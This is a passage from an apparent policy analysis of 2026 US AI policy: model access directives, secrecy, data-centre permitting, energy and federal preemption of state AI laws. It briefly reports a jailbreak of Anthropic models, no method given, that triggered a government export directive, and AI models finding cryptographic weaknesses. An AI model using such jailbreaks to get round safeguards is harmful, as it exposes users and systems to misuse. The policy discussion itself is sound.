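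Secrecy can also slow the leader down, which weakens this argument. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They add that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. A rule that let only citizens see the newest models would lock most engineers at such a lab out of their own work. If the loss of staff cancelled 18 of the 20 points, rejecting secrecy would show only that officials valued the prize at less than $3 trillion. If it cancelled all 20, even officials who firmly believed in the prize would reject secrecy.

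Secrecy would also deprive the industry of investment. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest cloud companies to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which investors tolerate because they expect the companies to sell the results. A government that stopped the sales would have to provide the money itself. Researchers also couldn't check or build on work they cannot read, and Rendall and colleagues worry that the public could not properly debate the risks.

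The drawbacks of secrecy depend on what a government tries to hide. Barring foreign staff loses talent, banning publication hinders science, and stopping sales loses revenue. Protecting model weights from theft requires spending on security and inconveniences staff, but it needn't slow research much. Even someone who believed in a decisive prize and feared an AI catastrophe would want the weights protected. A government's failure to require this protection is therefore stronger evidence that it doesn't believe in such a prize than its willingness to let scientists publish.

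### An order and a memorandum in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), in which he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This is one of the plainest official statements of belief in a decisive prize, because "decisive" and "enduring" come close to the definition of the prize.

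The instructions that follow are much more modest. Trump gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The partnerships might involve sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks, helping to vet staff and strengthening data-centre security. The memorandum sets no penalty for companies that decline.

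The memorandum's only penalty is that agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no supplier should be able to switch off or secretly alter an AI system that American troops depend on. This protects the government from its suppliers but does little to protect the suppliers' secrets from China.

Trump also told agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. In 2026 the government was trying to catch up with ordinary customers, unlike in 1945, when it had a weapon that nobody else had. The memorandum therefore looks more like a plan to buy technology faster than one to restrict access to it. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes both faster adoption and protection from foreign theft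 as aims.

Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a law firm's guide, the order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. It also directs national security agencies to create a framework for evaluating AI risks and a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity.

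The order's stated aims fit both a wish to protect a lead and a wish to prevent misuse. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among them stronger cyber defences and the protection of American technological advantages from foreign adversaries. The 30-day period fits the aim of preventing misuse much better. A month is long enough to find out whether a model could help hackers and to warn people whose systems are at risk, but it does little to protect a lead, because the developer can then sell the model abroad. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the order and the memorandum together as a turn towards a more cautious, custodial stance after an early period of giving companies a fairly free hand.

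### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Washington had previously aimed its export controls at AI chips and never at a model itself.

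The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that it was about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The government had seen a report in which Amazon researchers described a jailbreak of Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop essentially all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but its point about other models is serious because the government left those models on sale.

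By 1 July the government had lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned gradually, while Anthropic had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations.

The form of the directive suggests that officials were trying to protect a lead. An American criminal with the jailbreak posed as great a hacking risk as a foreign one, yet the order singled out foreigners and even locked out the company's own engineers. The limit on Mythos 5 also favoured Americans. But export law gives officials power over foreigners' access and not over Americans', so officials who wanted to stop a dangerous product quickly may have used the power they had.

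The directive's origins and short life support the misuse explanation. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Amazon contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had already raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Officials protecting a lead would have had no reason to wait for a jailbreak before barring foreigners from the best American models, or to let them back in afterwards. Personal politics may also have contributed. Axios reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly shown disdain for Anthropic, and that companies had to deal with personalities as much as policy.

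Bessent later pressed for action against Megaspeed, and the Treasury helped write the November remote-access rule. That rule and the June directive may therefore both reflect his influence, rather than being separate signs of what the American government believes.

The directive's immediate harm fell mostly on Anthropic and its customers, but it also damaged a programme Trump had created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American AI, from infrastructure to models. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that its willingness to abruptly cut off foreign access to the best models showed that decision-makers no longer cared about the programme's strategy.

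Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the directive, under terms that let anyone download and run it, and that a Japanese lab advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". The directive explains the advertising better than it explains the models, because a leading model takes much longer than a day to train. It more plausibly damaged trust, since foreign customers had just learned that Washington could cut off their software in an evening. The administration retreated within three weeks, which suggests that it would not accept such damage for long, though it may also have decided that the jailbreak was less dangerous than it had feared.

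### Limited releases and unpublished tests

The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI initially did so, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026. Trump's order of 2 June disclaims any licensing requirement, but the analysis concludes that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice. A request is even easier for officials to use than a letter, since they need not defend it in public or in court.

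Agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework for testing models before release. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about it. Officials may have wanted to stop developers from training models to pass the tests, stop hackers from learning what the government looks for, or avoid explaining why they treated one company more strictly than another. In June, Axios had described the administration's AI policy as a "shadow" policy, made case by case without clear rules.

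A rival could perhaps learn something from the point at which American testers start to worry, but much less than from the model itself. The framework is also government information, which officials withhold every day, and they give up little by doing so. Keeping it secret is therefore very weak evidence that the state believes in a decisive AI prize.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 30 November, Anthropic published research showing that an unreleased model had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* that Anthropic showed the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for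 today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in lattice cryptography.

Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to the newer standards. It listed several older methods to remove but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them, so readers could not work out where the new weaknesses were.

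On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses were different from the lattice results. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods.

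Within a week, Anthropic had published one set of results and helped suppress another. The main difference was that the suppressed results posed more danger to systems in use. A company trying to hide its models' abilities would also have withheld the lattice work, which showed rivals how good the models had become at cryptography.

The government's conduct is also consistent with trying to prevent harm. An intelligence agency that alone knew of a weakness in common encryption could use it to read foreign messages, and American officials restricted encryption exports in the 1990s in the hope of continuing to read them. By warning the public, the NSA encouraged China to replace the weak methods too. It probably gave up little advantage that it could have kept for long. The companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research, and the NSA said adversaries were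 already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

The companies also refused to publish exactly when they had made the discoveries, which suggests some interest in protecting a lead. A hacker would gain little from the dates, but a rival lab could use them to judge how fast American models were improving. The companies may equally have wanted to avoid questions about how quickly they had reported what they found.

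The warnings were costly for people outside the government. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply amid mixed messages from officials and companies, and that an official had to reassure the public that "the world is not ending". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton then reminded the companies of the commitments they made in the White House accord in September. Basu had summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government was relying on the companies' goodwill to protect discoveries it considered important enough to warn the whole country about.

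### How far this is from nuclear secrecy

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, partly because, they write, "We do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls" that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who in 2025 listed three signs that nobody was racing to AGI. Governments invested relatively little in the most advanced AI, talent still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers released the weights of many leading models. The list does not name secrecy, but secrets would be hard to keep while staff moved freely and anyone could download those models.

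The events of 2026 have weakened the claim only a little. The June directive interrupted the work of foreign staff at one company for less than three weeks. The remote-access rule tightened control of chips but withdrew the control on model weights. Washington has not come near the "born secret" rule of 1946. Open models have also spread, which is the opposite of nuclear secrecy. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, though its users are not typical of all AI users.

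Nuclear secrecy also began without a law, which complicates the comparison with AI policy. In 1940, American physicists agreed among themselves to withhold papers on nuclear fission, six years before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to withhold their methods resembles that agreement more than the Act, and it could likewise lead to stricter controls.

Congress in 1946 also had a nuclear monopoly to protect, whereas Graylin and Rosenwasser place several Chinese labs at or near the frontier of AI. If rivals already know most of what American labs know, hiding the rest would add little to the American chance of winning, and even officials who firmly believed in the prize might not think secrecy worth losing staff and sales. So the lack of nuclear-style secrecy could reflect doubt about the prize or doubt that secrecy would work.

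That excuse does not explain why the government failed to require companies to guard their model weights. Even a rival that is only slightly behind gains from stealing the newest model, and a security standard would not drive away foreign engineers or customers. Yet the June memorandum offered help only to companies that wanted it. In December Anthropic and OpenAI were still tightening security around their strongest models after finding that those models could weaken the internet's encryption. A government convinced that lasting dominance was at stake would have had reason to demand tighter security earlier, and to pay for it where companies would not.

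### Secrecy that outsiders cannot see

Secrecy is harder for outsiders to assess than the other levers. They can read a chip rule or a court ruling on state law, but a well-run classified programme leaves little trace. The memorandum ordered a classified annex by 3 September 2026, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the annex contains a plan for locking down the labs or a list of routine procedures.

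Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 governments believe in a decisive AI prize, and that 60 percent of believers and 5 percent of the others impose strict secrecy on AI. If outsiders could see all of this secrecy, they would find 84 governments without it, 8 of them believers. The estimated chance that one of those 84 believes in the prize should therefore fall from 20 to about 10 percent. But if outsiders notice only half the secrecy, 92 governments will seem to have none, and 14 of them will be believers, so the estimate should fall only to about 15 percent. An observer who forgets about hidden secrecy will underestimate how many governments believe in the prize.

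The bias is smaller for some kinds of secrecy than for others. A government can hide an annex, a budget line or a team of security advisers inside a lab, but it can't easily hide the withdrawal of a product that hundreds of millions of people use, or a ban on foreign staff at a company that employs many of them. It also can't hide a halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, concluded that there was a secret bomb project, and wrote to Stalin. Someone looking for a similar halt in AI research in early December 2026 would have found Anthropic's lattice papers on a public website and a joint announcement from two companies that they were withholding other results.

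## Electricity and faster permits for data centres

A data centre is much harder to hide than a secret research programme. The largest planned centres draw a gigawatt or more, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and their developers need land, power lines and usually the approval of a county board. Electricity is the biggest obstacle to opening them, according to Blum (2026) in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. An official who expected AI to bring lasting dominance would want to remove that obstacle, and faster approval costs the Treasury almost nothing. But an official who only wanted more pipelines or cheaper power would also want faster approval, so it matters which projects Washington sped up and which it slowed down.

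### Five delays between a plan and a working data centre

A developer first needs a site with enough land and water, close to a high-capacity power line. Finding and buying one can take a few months to a year, and construction takes about two years.

*Environmental review* applies to fewer projects than one would expect from the political argument. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 makes federal agencies study the effects of their own decisions, so it covers a data centre only if the project needs federal land, money or permits. A data centre on private farmland may need neither a short assessment, which takes about a year, nor a full impact statement, which takes two to three.

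To provide a *grid connection*, the local utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra load, then builds whatever is missing. In 2024 the utility Dominion warned that large new data centres in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of them, could wait up to seven years to be connected.

Data centres also need generating capacity. Gas turbine makers have orders stretching to about 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power projects finished in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting up. Many data-centre developers now plan their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

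*Local consent* can take a few months where a county wants the tax revenue, but may never come where residents object. Data Center Watch, run by the security firm 10a Labs, estimated in 2025 that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects.

Developers work on several of these steps at once, so the slowest one sets the opening date. Suppose a project needs two years of environmental review followed by two years of construction, and its five-year wait for a grid connection starts on the same day as the review. Abolishing the review would not open the data centre any sooner, because the finished building would still have to wait for power. Faster permits improve a country's chance of winning an AI race only if permits were delaying the projects.

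### Which delays Washington has shortened

President Biden signed the first order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites for the most advanced data centres and set a goal of having them running by the end of 2027. Developers would pay the full cost, supply new clean power and meet security standards.

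Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, and the power plants, lines and equipment that serve them. Projects with at least $500 million of committed private capital can qualify for loans, tax breaks and other help. Agencies must look for *categorical exclusions*, types of action that normally have no significant environmental effect and so need no detailed study. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, the order presumes that this funding alone does not require a federal review.

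The order also opened federal land to data centres. The Energy Department had chosen four of its sites by the end of July 2025, and has since announced projects at old uranium plants in Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky. Brookfield, the Paducah developer, plans a $100 billion complex with its own gas plant and batteries, according to an Associated Press report, *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). Counties have less control over federal land, so local consent is also less of an obstacle there. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, lists overcoming local opposition among the officials' aims.

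Grid connections have proved harder. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states, while states control most other parts of the electricity business. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider taking charge of connections for customers drawing more than 20 megawatts. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead found that the regional grid operators' rules appeared inadequate for data centres, and told the operators to address this. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if they failed, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

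The Department of Energy (2026) applauded the June decision, but Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that it fell short of what the administration wanted. In October FERC rejected most of a plan that would have let PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, cut back power to large customers that had not brought matching generation. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC thought this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. PJM then proposed studying new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

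The Energy Department has used emergency powers under the Federal Power Act to keep existing power plants running. The powers let it order a plant to operate for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025 it stopped the Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing, eight days before the planned date. It has renewed that order repeatedly and issued similar ones for other ageing plants. These orders help everyone on the grid and do not bring any particular data centre online sooner.

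Trump signed the newest measure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 3 December 2026. It sets deadlines for federal reviews (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*). According to Blum, it also narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for presidents to withdraw permits.

| Step | Typical time | Main federal measure | Position in early December 2026 |
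|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Months to a year | Leases on federal land | Projects announced in Ohio and Kentucky |
| Environmental review | None, or one to three years | July 2025 order; December 2026 law | Order in force; law two days old |
| Grid connection | Up to seven years | FERC's orders to grid operators | Operators' new plans filed in November |
| Generation | About five years | Emergency orders | Renewed repeatedly since May 2025 |
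| Local consent | Months, or never | Federal land, where counties have less control | Opposition growing |

These measures have probably sped up few projects so far, though an exact count would require knowing how long each would have taken without them. Brookfield has only recently been chosen for Paducah, the plans that grid operators filed in November were still proposals, and the December law has had no time to work. The measures have done least to shorten the waits for grid connections and new power plants, which usually determine when a data centre opens.

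### Who pays for the speed

Households pay some of the cost through their electricity bills. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available when demand peaks. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centres, including ones that utilities only expected. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it. The Campbell plant's owner said that running the plant under the emergency orders had a net cost of $80 million over roughly the first four months, which customers in several states share.

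Leslie Abrahams predicted a problem of this kind in Girishankar's *Experts React* (2025), a collection of comments by CSIS scholars. Abrahams argued that the July 2025 order offered technology companies cheap land and fast permits without making them pay for the power plants and lines they needed, so utilities would spread the cost across all their customers. Abrahams also objected that the order steered public loans and grants away from energy projects that would have helped more people.

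Making data centres pay their share of grid costs is hard. Paullin (2026), in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, reports that engineers can easily trace a local substation to one data centre, but an upgrade to a regional line may benefit customers in several states.

Neighbours bear the noise, the construction and the demand for water. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner in November, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere feared for their dwindling water supplies.

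Burning fossil fuels to power data centres warms the climate, and nobody is billed for the damage. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt data centre running on gas all year would emit about 3.5 million tonnes, roughly as much as 760,000 American cars. Leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the warming, and each coal plant that the emergency orders keep open also adds to it.

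None of these groups made the decisions. Officials who speed up a data centre's construction face consequences only when voters blame them, as many voters did in 2026.

### What Washington did for AI alone

Developers, gas companies, equipment makers and construction unions all gain from faster permits and support them, so their adoption is very weak evidence that a state believes in a decisive AI prize. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) promises 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah. Energy Secretary Chris Wright also said the project would help the United States win the AI race, but an official who wanted only the jobs would have chosen the same project.

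The administration had begun relaxing permits well before it turned to data centres. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced that it would finish some environmental reviews in 14 days and others in 28, for oil, gas, coal, uranium and several other resources. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration told agencies to remove rules that hindered AI "consistent with" an existing order on deregulation. The federal government had sped up permits for gas terminals and mines for years, so data centres were mostly an addition to the industries it already favoured.

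The December law has even less to do with AI. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a substitute text by the bill's sponsors, has 84 section headings, two of which refer to data centres or other large computing loads. One of those sections provides for collecting data on how much power such sites use, and the other provides help for communities that host them. Nine sections are about geothermal energy. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) advertises faster permits, lower costs and more jobs.

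Supporters disagreed about whether BAAJA was a data centre law. Blum thinks it is one in effect, because power is the main obstacle to data centres. Evergreen Action, a climate group, rejects that description in the title of *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), while Cha and Kircher (2026), in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, told congressional staff that it would speed up data centres against voters' wishes and do little or nothing to lower electricity bills. A law that can win votes from people with such different views is weak evidence of what any of them expects from AI.

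Three measures were more specific to AI, and so are better evidence that the administration gives it special priority. The July 2025 order limits its benefits to large AI sites, the Energy Department offered land specifically for AI data centres, and Wright made his request to FERC because of those data centres' demand for power. The measures also match what the industry was asking for, and officials had to give up little more than some unused land.

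### The backlash and the midterm elections

The policy began to hurt its supporters politically in 2026. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

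Democrats led the criticism, but some of the pressure came from Republicans. In Wisconsin, David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, at first opposed a moratorium but changed position after a Republican opponent attacked him from the other side of the issue. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas after calling for an end to a sales tax exemption for data centres, which one research group projects will cost the state about $3.3 billion.

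The number of seats the issue decided is uncertain. The Associated Press reports that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, although doubts about them often merged with worries about the cost of living, a main theme of Democratic campaigns. Tucker called the promise to fight data centres critical to winning in Texas, but winners tend to credit the issues they campaigned on. Republicans probably lost some votes over data centres, but they would probably have lost the House even if data centres had not been an issue.

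Trump kept defending data centres during the campaign. On 31 August he wrote that communities refusing them would end up "backwards and poor", and that China "could not be happier" with the opposition (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Led by Trump, GOP Extol Data Centers*). Defending an unpopular industry two months before an election is better evidence of conviction than signing a popular permit order. But most of Trump's argument was about jobs and taxes, and a president who believed that data centres make towns rich would defend them even if he gave no thought to lasting dominance. Trump was also not on the ballot, so Republican candidates took more of the electoral risk than he did.

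The House responded in September by passing the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill's principle is that customers using 100 megawatts or more should pay for the upgrades they cause, which the Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supports. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing, according to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026). Martucci's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026) reports that special tariffs for very large customers had multiplied since early 2025, many with upfront payments and exit fees.

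The December law follows the same approach. The outgoing Congress passed it, the Senate on 19 November and the House on 1 December by 249 votes to 176. Wright said that developers must now supply their own power and pay upfront so that local electricity bills do not rise. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres would pay $55 billion towards transmission, $35 billion more than under current policy. The increase is about 5 percent of what the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, so it is unlikely to slow them much.

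Washington therefore kept the faster permits after they became unpopular, and made them easier to defend by charging the companies. Someone who believed in the prize might well have done this to keep angry voters from slowing construction, but so might any party that wanted the pipelines and transmission lines. Most House Democrats voted no, but 46 voted yes. Blum thought any version of the bill would be less likely to pass once Democrats took control in January. The timing suggests that supporters wanted to act while they still had the votes.

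Opposition has continued since the signing. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law*, reports concern in Loudoun County, at the centre of Virginia's cluster, that the law will bring more data centres and higher utility bills.

### The power that Washington turned away

If electricity limits American AI, a government that expects a decisive prize should want all the electricity it can get. The Trump administration has instead worked against wind and solar, two of the sources that developers could build soonest. Its July 2025 order on data centres favours gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and leaves out wind and solar. The tax law that Trump signed the same month ended credits for wind and solar farms that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. The Interior Department also began requiring the secretary's office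 to approve routine wind and solar decisions.

The clearest case came in December 2025, when the department halted work on five offshore wind farms, citing a risk of interference with military radar. One was Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind, a 2.6-gigawatt project off the state with the most data centres. Because wind varies, it should average about 1.1 gigawatts, enough for a very large data centre. Courts let construction of the wind farms resume within weeks.

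Officials argue that AI data centres run day and night and the wind does not. Gas plants and batteries can cover much of the difference, however, and gas turbines are in short supply. Letting a nearly finished wind farm open would also have required very little of the administration. In the invented example earlier in the report, refusing an easy step lowered the estimate of belief much more than taking it raised the estimate, and the same should apply to this refusal. It suggests that Trump's dislike of wind power, which is much older than his interest in AI, mattered more to him than the extra electricity.

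The government has also handled federal land without urgency. In October 2025 the Energy Department promoted two data centre sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Army had taken about 59,000 acres within months in 1942. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had asked for and had turned to Ohio and Kentucky. Officials who thought lasting dominance depended on the next gigawatt would probably have wanted sites in all three states, though the department may have found better sites elsewhere.

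In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed much stronger measures. In "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least five gigawatts, the government would use emergency provisions in environmental law and a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act. It would also put AI projects first in line for turbines and transformers. In return, companies would have to protect their models against the best foreign hackers. Federal officials have adopted the proposals on land and some of the exclusions, but not the full package.

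The security condition is the most telling omission, because even a cautious believer in a decisive AI prize would want it. The federal government had land, permits and loans that companies wanted, and could have asked for better protection of model weights in exchange. Biden's order attached security standards to federal sites, but Trump's replacement left them out.

The December law may slightly loosen the restrictions on wind power. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) reports that it limits the government's ability to undo approvals for projects that already have a final permit. This should make it harder to repeat the halt of December 2025. Wind farms still waiting for a permit will depend on agencies that Trump controls for another two years.

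## Overriding state AI laws

States can slow AI by obstructing data centres or by regulating models. Since 2025 Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating models, arguing that 50 sets of rules could make the country lose its race with China. Preempting state laws takes almost no public money, and Congress has done it before for telephone companies and internet taxes. Trying it for AI is therefore weak evidence that officials believe in a decisive prize, unless they gave up something important to get it.

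### How Washington can displace a state law

The surest way to override state AI laws is a federal statute, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can expressly forbid state rules on a subject. Courts can also find *implied preemption*, where a state law conflicts with a federal one or Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only under powers Congress gave them.

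An executive order cannot override state AI laws alone, because it is an instruction to federal officials. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made this point days before Trump signed the order of December 2025, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made it four days after the signing. EPIC has opposed each federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

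The Justice Department can still ask a court to strike down a state law, for example because it burdens trade between states or restricts speech. The trade argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which lived in other states.

Washington can also attach conditions to federal money, but agencies generally need authorization from Congress to do so. Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement* reports that a federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the administration from tying public safety grants to states' cooperation on immigration. States that lost money over their AI laws could make a similar argument.

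### The moratorium and the order that followed it

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

Senate rules keep provisions with no real effect on the budget out of such bills, so senators turned the ban into a condition on broadband money. Ted Cruz, its main champion, then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal because she worried about children and the musicians whom Tennessee protects from AI imitation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

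Three weeks later, in its AI Action Plan, archived in AGORA, the administration told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related grants, but not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. In November, Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, then left it out.

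Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025. Its text in the Federal Register set out several steps, most of them with deadlines:

- The attorney general would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on the list would lose access to leftover broadband funds, which came to roughly $20 billion nationwide.
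- Agencies would consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.
- White House advisers would draft a statute for Congress.

The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January in a one-page memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). It repeats Trump's sentence about "dominance across many domains", and most of the rest also comes from the order.

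### What lawsuits and bills achieved in 2026

Colorado was the only state that Trump's order singled out. Its 2024 AI Act covered businesses that used AI to make decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection grounds. About two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case. The National Law Review describes this as the first federal attempt under the order to invalidate a state AI law.

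No judge decided whether the law was valid. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, because legislators were expected to rewrite the act. The governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, had wanted the act revised since he signed it. On 14 May he signed a milder law based mainly on notices to consumers, so the federal lawsuit at most sped up a retreat that the governor and the industry already wanted.

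In July xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not consider whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company appealed the same day.

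Trump had given the FTC until 11 March, but its commissioners did not vote to seek comments on a draft statement until 1 July. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that Colorado had already replaced its AI Act, the draft's main example of a law that federal rules might override.

Supporters of preemption in Congress began offering federal regulation in exchange. A 269-page House draft of 4 June would have barred states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also have required large developers to deal with catastrophic risks and be audited twice a year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). House Democrats rejected it within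 hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In the Senate, a September draft combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

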